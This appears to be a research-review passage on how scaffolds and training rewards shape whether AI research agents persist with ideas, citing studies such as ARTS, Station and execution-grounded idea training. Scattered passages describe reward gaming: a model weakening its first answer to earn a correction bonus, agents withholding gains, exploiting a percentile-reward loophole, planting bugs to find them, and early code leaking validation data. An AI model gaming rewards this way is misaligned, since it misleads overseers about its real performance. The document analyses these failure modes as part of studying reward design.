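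Agents could also persist with an idea. On the chip task, one team had reached 1,201 cycles before it forgot. A fresh agent tried a new way of reading data, which was slower, at 1,409 cycles. Its second attempt only matched the starting point. It then borrowed a trick from a teammate's code and reached 1,136 cycles, the largest single improvement of that round. Tan and colleagues believe the agent would have given up without the teammate's trick, but they didn't test this.

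### What should a fresh agent know?

Discarding the history can add depth because the best program contains much of what earlier experiments achieved. A new agent can build on that program without reading the old conversation or any hasty conclusions in it about what is impossible. But depth also depends on learning from failures, which the program doesn't record. Suppose the bird agent in run B discovers that its outlining tool cuts off the legs of wading birds, then forgets everything except its best classifier. If that classifier doesn't include a fix, the next agent will have to discover the problem again.

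Keeping only the best solution also disadvantages ideas that start slowly, such as the untuned Transformer, which would be discarded at the first reset.

Other scaffolds keep more history, such as the digests of past attempts that Tam and colleagues tested. No study has compared such digests with keeping none in the same system, so it isn't clear how much history is best.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) stores the full record in the scaffold and starts every agent fresh. An Advisor reads a summary of all the directions tried so far and assigns experiments to parallel Workers. Each Worker sees only its assignment, its own best code and the result of its last attempt.

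Two of the system's rules keep ideas from being rejected too early. When a Worker starts a new direction, its first working program becomes the baseline for its later ones, even if that program scores well below the best solution found elsewhere. Autoresearch would discard such a program immediately. The summary also lists crashes separately from experiments that ran properly but produced no improvement, so the Advisor is less likely to mistake a bug for evidence against an idea.

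In three runs on the simulated-chip task, this system beat all nine runs of three rival systems. On four long software tasks, it trailed the best rival after a quarter of the budget but led on all four at the end, so a short test would have ranked it too low. Each system had only one run per software task.

One rival run shows a drawback of continuing the same conversation. It made its last improvement after 231 million tokens and continued to a billion tokens. In 98 per cent of its final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. The scaffold restarted them, but each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

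### Broad first, then deep

A scaffold can also assign breadth and depth to separate stages. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to look for ways to make a coding agent's scaffold use fewer tokens. The agents proposed 152 directions. Before running any experiments, the system examined records of earlier runs for avoidable work and selected only directions tied to a specific source of waste. Each selected direction then had its own isolated loop, in which one agent implemented the change, another reviewed it, and the first revised it until it passed. A direction that failed could stop without affecting the others.

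The researchers chose the acceptance rules before the search. A change had to save tokens or money while keeping performance within set limits. After more than 3,000 runs in 535 test environments, four mechanisms remained. On tasks not used in the search, the four together cut costs by about a third, but the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0.

The selection step is the most useful part for research agents. Successive halving drops ideas after a few weak scores, whereas this system first checked whether the problem an idea would solve existed. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare their pipeline with another way of dividing the same budget, and they say their counts don't establish a scaling law. The study therefore shows that a broad-to-deep search can work, but not that it works best.

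Changing the search strategy may not produce better ideas. *Heuresis* (2026) compares six strategies on language-model training, reinforcement learning and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). One strategy is greedy, two keep archives of earlier attempts, one evolves separate populations and two seek unfamiliar ideas. The choice of strategy affected how good, varied and novel the ideas were, but none improved the trade-off between quality and novelty. No idea in the 3,222 scored runs was rated "Original". A few had only a minor similarity to earlier work, and just one of those ranked in the top ten for quality.

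*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) likewise reports that genuine novelty was rare among 252 of the best solutions from AI research agents. The novel solutions mostly used familiar components in ways that depended on an insight into the task. An agent might reach such an insight by working on one problem for longer, but neither study tested this.

### When does commitment lock in a bad idea?

A commitment rule matters only when an agent wants to leave. Suppose that a share $p$ of the ideas it wants to leave would eventually succeed, each with a value of $V$. If the rule forces $m$ more experiments, and each would have gained $w$ on other ideas, then the rule is worthwhile only if

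$$pV > mw$$

Suppose a success is worth 5 points and the rule makes an agent run 20 more experiments on an idea it wants to leave, each of which could have gained 0.1 points elsewhere. The rule then helps only if more than 40 per cent of the ideas the agent wants to leave are good. It therefore suits agents that often leave good ideas, and harms agents whose judgement is already sound.

Station's rule can waste much of an agent's time. An agent stays for at most 150 ticks and spends the first 20 in isolation, which leaves time for two full commitments. A bad proposal can use up nearly half of that remaining time, and the Supervisor doesn't screen proposals for quality. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75 per cent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for concentrating on minor details. These ratings are one person's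 opinion and leave out the proposals that led towards the known findings, but they suggest that the rule kept many agents on questions of little interest. Station can absorb some of these losses because its agents pursue different directions, whereas a single agent under the same rule could lose much of its run.

Staying on one idea also doesn't ensure that an agent uses its time to learn. In the task on recurrent networks, agents often worked on improving the networks' memory, which gave them a clear number to raise, and neglected the question of how the networks represent time. The Supervisor had no reason to object, because improving memory was still a legitimate direction.

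A better rule might let an agent drop an idea if it gets a result that it had agreed in advance would count against it. Before starting, the bird agent could write that it will drop the background hypothesis if accurate, hand-drawn outlines bring no improvement. A crash or a badly drawn outline wouldn't be a fair test, so the agent would have to continue. Station's rule doesn't include this exception, since the Supervisor must refuse almost every early request to leave. Nobody appears to have compared the two rules.

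Another safeguard is to commit some copies of an agent to an idea and leave others free to explore, much as Wen and colleagues gave each of their Claude agents a different starting point. But if the scaffold then keeps whichever copy scores highest, it may discard an idea that needs more time. This may have happened on the code-breaking task, where a single computation could run for up to two days. Fork-and-flush solved an average of 144.6 of the 200 puzzles, about 11 fewer than uninterrupted runs.

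## Which training rewards could teach persistence?

A commitment rule can keep an agent on an idea, but the agent may return to its earlier behavior without the rule. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it might teach persistence that carries over between scaffolds. In the most direct attempt so far, researchers rewarded a model for the measured results of its research ideas, and it learned to propose simple ideas that rarely failed. Rewarding the best attempt, or progress within an attempt, looks more promising, but nobody appears to have trained agents this way on research that lasts for days.

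### What training reinforces

An episode is the stretch of work that training scores as a unit. If an episode ends as soon as the model has proposed an idea, the model can learn which ideas to propose but not when to give one up, because it never faces that decision. To learn persistence, a model needs episodes that include a disappointing result and the choice of whether to continue with the idea.

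Training also has to assign credit to the choices that led to the reward. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. With a single reward at the end, every choice gets the same credit. Suppose the bird agent in run B does ten useful experiments and wastes two on a hunch. If the run beats the group's average, training reinforces the hunch too, but if a bug ruins the final classifier, training makes the ten useful experiments less likely.

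According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as runs get longer. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) shows this effect in agents that operate phones. On some tasks of 14 or more steps, training with only a final reward stopped helping after 200 updates and led to repetitive loops. A version that also gave credit to earlier steps kept improving.

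### Average results and best results

Suppose a safe idea always raises a score by 1 point, while a risky idea raises it by 5 points one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. The safe idea earns 1 on average and the risky one 0.5, so rewarding the average result teaches the model to propose the safe idea. Now suppose the model makes $k$ attempts and only the best one counts. The safe idea still earns 1, but the risky idea earns an average of

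$$5\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

This is 0.95 for two attempts, 1.36 for three and 2.85 for eight. Rewarding the best of several attempts also encourages variety, because repeating a safe idea that another attempt has already used doesn't raise the best score.

Rewarding an agent for its best result also rewards noise, because the best of several worthless attempts can look like a real gain. Researchers can remove most of this false gain by rerunning the best attempt with new seeds before giving the reward.

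Willingness to take risks is also different from persistence, since an agent could do well with eight brief, risky attempts. This reward favours long work on an idea only if each attempt is long enough for that work to produce a better result.

### Rewarding ideas for their measured results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written idea into a measured result. Its Implementer gives a language model the idea and the baseline code and requests ten versions of the code changes. If a version doesn't fit the code, the model can revise it up to twice. The Implementer passes on the first version that fits. The Scheduler then finds free GPUs, and the Worker runs the experiment and records the results.

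The researchers used this system in two environments. In the pre-training environment, ideas had to improve the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters within 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the model's loss (its prediction error) on validation text. In the post-training environment, ideas had to improve the GRPO algorithm used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics, and the reward was the model's accuracy on validation problems. An idea whose code failed received a reward of 0 in both environments. The researchers kept the validation code out of the agents' reach, partly because early versions had repeatedly given the small model access to the words it was supposed to predict.

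They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, with 128 ideas per round for pre-training and 256 for post-training. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training and from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The model had converged on simple ideas. At the start of pre-training, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced one standard normalisation layer with another or averaged the model's weights over the course of training. By round 68, 119 of the 128 did. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complex, so shorter reasoning received higher rewards.

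The scale of the reward made this worse. The unmodified pre-training code has a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307. The best loss that any model reached in the study's separate evolutionary search was 3.141, which would give 0.318. Even an idea that good would have to run successfully 96.5 per cent of the time to match the average reward of a change that does nothing and never crashes. In post-training, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, and it would have to run successfully 69 per cent of the time. The trained model's average reward was still below that of the unmodified code in both environments, so much of its improvement may have come from avoiding crashes.

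The evolutionary search left the models' weights unchanged. It ran for ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. After the first round, it prompted the models both for variants combining ideas that had beaten the baseline and for completely new ideas. The share of variants started at half and grew. In post-training, the search produced the 69.4 per cent result, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. In pre-training, it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

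Search found much better ideas than training did, but the comparison isn't fair, because the search used stronger models and showed them earlier results. In the main training runs, the model saw only the baseline code and each episode ended with one idea, so these runs couldn't have taught it when to persist. The experiment is still good evidence that this reward narrows a model's ideas.

### Rewarding the best attempt

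Several methods reward a model for its best result across several attempts instead of its average result. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model to maximise the expected best reward in a set of samples. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such training keeps a model's choices varied, while ordinary training makes them much more uniform. These methods suit problems with many possible approaches, but many assume that an answer is either right or wrong, whereas research results usually vary in degree.

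Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a continuous score and train a model on the one problem it is trying to solve. Instead of the average reward, they maximise

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this ranks ideas by their average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the ranking depends more on each idea's highest rewards. In the example of the safe and risky ideas, the risky one ranks higher once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.3. The researchers adjust $\beta$ during training, because a high value early on makes training unstable and a low value later makes small improvements count for too little.

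The method also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It chooses among them partly by the best result reached from each, not the average, so a line of work with one success can continue despite many failures. A bonus for rarely used starting points keeps the search from concentrating on a few.

The researchers tested these parts separately on a competition to write a fast GPU program. Every version made 25,600 attempts with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

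| Training | Reuses earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the highest rewards | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the highest rewards | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. When attempts could build on earlier ones, training on the average reward still helped little, but favouring the highest rewards cut the running time by about 40 per cent. This suggests that favouring the highest rewards works best when an agent can also build on earlier attempts. However, the comparison covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

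The method also set new records on two mathematical problems, for about $500 per problem. But it trains a model to solve one problem, and nobody tested whether the model became more persistent on others. The search rule, rather than the model, also decided which earlier solution to continue.

### ARTS: choosing what to continue

The ARTS system of Juneja and colleagues leaves that decision to the model. One model, the "scientist", chooses an earlier experiment to build on and proposes the next hypothesis. Another, the "executor", writes and runs the code. Whenever an experiment scores more than 20 per cent below its parent, the scientist must read the experiment's logs and decide whether the idea or the implementation was wrong. If it decides the implementation was wrong, its next experiment must try the same kind of change again with the error fixed.

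In one task, agents had to classify harmful brain activity from recordings, and lower scores were better. ARTS started with an image-recognition network that scored 0.557, and its next two variants did worse. According to the logs, both were still improving when training ended, so the scientist kept the approach and eventually reached 0.467. The tree search AIRA started with a similar idea and a better score, 0.513, but moved to other approaches. Two of its later experiments scored 4.08 and 9.43, and it never returned to the original idea.

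ARTS got the best result on 16 of 22 tasks, and its average normalised score was 15.3 per cent higher than that of the strongest rival. But it used OpenAI's o3 as its scientist, while the rival systems used Gemini 3 Flash for both reasoning and coding. With Gemini 3 Flash as its scientist, ARTS barely improved on the baseline on two hard tasks. Its lead may therefore come as much from o3 as from separating ideas from implementations.

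A second version, ARTS*, trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as the scientist during the search. Each episode is one decision about which experiment to continue and what to try next. The reward depends on how the resulting score compares with all the scores so far.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid score | −0.5 |
| Below the baseline | −0.2 |
| At least the baseline, but below the 70th percentile | 0 |
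| At or above the 70th percentile | 1 |

Training raised the small model's average score on 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. In the maze task, other searches had dropped the idea of a recurrent memory, but the trained model returned to it and developed it. The trained model's average reward on this task was 53.0, compared with 30.4 for the untrained model. The size of that gain is uncertain because the untrained model's results varied widely across its three runs.

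The researchers also compared rewards on three tasks. The percentile reward scored 1.03, and rewarding only a new best result scored 0.29. However, the scores used to calculate the 1.03 are almost identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the untrained o3 scientist. Using the trained small model's own scores gives about 0.76, which is still well above 0.29. New bests become rare as a search goes on, so rewarding only those gives the model little to learn from.

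Single-decision episodes also worked better than episodes covering a whole search tree, averaging 1.48 versus 0.89 on four tasks. Single-decision episodes make it clear which decision led to a reward, but they don't reward patience. If an idea needs three poor experiments before it works, the first three decisions get no reward or a penalty.

The percentile reward also has a loophole. An agent could resubmit the best program with a trivial change and get a reward of 1 every time, because matching the threshold counts as success. The trained models don't seem to have done this, since they tried 6 to 10 kinds of strategy per task. The scaffold made the scientist list several different hypotheses before each choice, which may have prevented it.

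### Rewarding progress within a run

A progress reward can give credit to an experiment that doesn't immediately raise the score. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested this on mathematical reasoning. They divide a chain of reasoning into blocks and estimate the chance of a correct answer if the model has to stop after each one. If $J_j$ is that chance after block $j$, the block earns a bonus of

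$$r_j = J_j - J_{j-1}$$

Suppose the chance of success is 20 per cent at the start, then 20, 60, 50 and 90 per cent after each of four blocks. Each block earns the change in that chance, so the rewards are 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. A block can earn a bonus by ruling out a tempting mistake, even if it contains no better answer. A reward given only at the end would give all four blocks the same credit.

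On five maths tests, this method raised one small model's average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for training on the final answer alone. Penalising length to discourage padding lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The gains are modest, and Qu and colleagues trained only small maths models.

In research, the same reward would require many extra experiments, because a diagnosis may help only later ones. Researchers would have to let copies of the agent continue from each point where they measure progress. If they measured progress after each of 24 experiments, and had four copies each run five more, they would need 480 extra experiments.

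Companies now train agents on much longer tasks. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trained a Qwen model on software projects that take hours and about 700,000 tokens per attempt. When an attempt runs out of time, the system scores the unfinished work instead of counting it as a complete failure. The model's score on a test of building whole software projects rose from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent in 48 training steps. But the system still gives the same credit to every part of an attempt that it selects for training, so it can't distinguish a good decision to persist from a bad one.

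*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a more targeted method. It finds the point in an attempt where an important correction was needed, restores the files and programs to their state at that point, and gives the model a hint. Training then concentrates on what the model does next. Researchers could use this to train an agent at the moment it is about to abandon an idea, but they would first need to know that abandoning it was a mistake.

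These tasks involve software, web searches and documents, where someone can usually specify success in advance. Even there, agents have difficulty learning from long episodes. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents to search for and combine information over up to 75 tool calls, reports that rewards rose extremely slowly at first.

### Paying agents to improve their own results

Rewarding an agent for improving on its earlier work could teach persistence, but it could also teach the agent to do worse at first. Suppose two bird agents each run four experiments and finish 4 points above the starting code. The open agent reports its gains as soon as it finds them, which gives 3, 3, 4 and 4 points. The withholding agent could do the same but reports gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

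| What the reward pays for | Open agent | Withholding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | 4 | 4 |
| Each new best, 1 point | 2 | 4 |
| Gain over the agent's own first result | 1 | 3 |
| Each rise in the best score, counted from the starting code | 4 | 4 |

The last reward removes the advantage of withholding because its total always equals the final gain. It still credits each experiment with the gain it produced, but it gives no credit to an experiment that only explains a failure. For example, run B's test with hand-drawn outlines would have received none if it hadn't also reduced errors.

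Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing a model learn to weaken its first answer so that it would have something to correct. They therefore give full reward for a correct first answer, and first-answer accuracy didn't fall in their final runs.

Another defence is to limit which rewards each answer is credited with. An earlier method, SCoRe, adds a bonus of ten times the improvement between a first and second answer. If both answers were credited with the total reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 and two right answers would earn 2, so the model could gain by getting the first answer wrong. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that SCoRe credits each answer only with its own immediate reward, so the first gains nothing from the later bonus. The same rule would make it hard to reward an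 early experiment for helping a later one succeed.

### Paying for effort

Rewarding long reasoning or many linked experiments encourages padding. Si and colleagues tried a length bonus to keep their model's reasoning from getting shorter. The reasoning stayed long, but the total reward didn't rise. They also tried a penalty for repeating earlier ideas, which kept the ideas varied without clearly improving them. They stopped both trials early, so neither result is conclusive.

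A reward for long chains of dependent experiments would have the same weakness. An agent could test two learning rates, halve the better one and repeat. Each experiment would formally depend on the last, but the agent would learn little from it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that kept collecting points for good behaviour while its accuracy fell. The proposed remedy is to award those points only when the final answer is correct. For research agents, this would stop failed runs from earning points by padding. But an agent with a good result could still pad the rest of its run to earn points, and a careful investigation of a bad idea would earn none.

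### Paying for a correct diagnosis

Training could reward the agent for correctly diagnosing whether the idea or its implementation caused a failure. ARTS calls for this judgement but doesn't reward it directly. Training would need failures with known causes, such as bugs that researchers have planted in implementations of good ideas.

If 80 per cent of the failures in training came from bugs and the rest from bad ideas, an agent could be right 80 per cent of the time by always blaming the code. It would then keep trying to fix the code when the idea was bad. Using equal numbers of each kind of failure would remove this shortcut. Researchers should also reward the agent only for finding bugs that they planted, or it might learn to write bugs and then find them.

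Abbasloo and Cheng tested a similar reward on questions with known answers. Their model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether that argument is right and then answers again. The training rewards correct judgements and equally penalises giving up a right answer and rejecting a valid correction. When another model challenged its answers, the trained Qwen3-8B kept right answers 78.0 per cent of the time, up from 30.6 per cent before training. It accepted valid corrections 73.4 per cent of the time, down from 97.0 per cent.

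The average of the two rates rose by about 12 points, which is encouraging evidence that training can teach a model to stand its ground more selectively. The reward for the ruling itself seems to have contributed less. The rewarded model held on more often and yielded less often than a version that had to give a ruling but earned nothing for it, but the average did not clearly change. A reward for diagnosis could similarly make a research agent more stubborn without improving its diagnoses.

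### Paying for a justified stop

An agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless idea if it is neither rewarded for stopping nor penalized for trying again. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models guess and check answers to science questions instead of reporting that they failed. If training scores only the final answer, a model that gives up loses its chance of being rewarded for a correct guess.

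Suppose a successful idea earns 1, stopping on a true dead end earns $s$, and everything else earns 0. If an idea has probability $p$ of succeeding with more work, the agent should continue when

$$p > s(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 1$, the agent should give up any idea with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. With $s = 0.25$, it should give up only below 20 per cent. A large reward for stopping therefore teaches the agent to switch ideas too early, while a very small one teaches it to keep working on hopeless ideas. The right value depends on how long the work would take and what else the agent could do with the budget.

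This reward also requires tasks where researchers know which ideas are dead ends. If researchers plant these dead ends, an agent might learn to recognise them by superficial signs, such as an unusually tidy log, and give up only on those. To catch this, researchers could test the agent on dead ends from real projects, mixed with good ideas that had equally poor first results.
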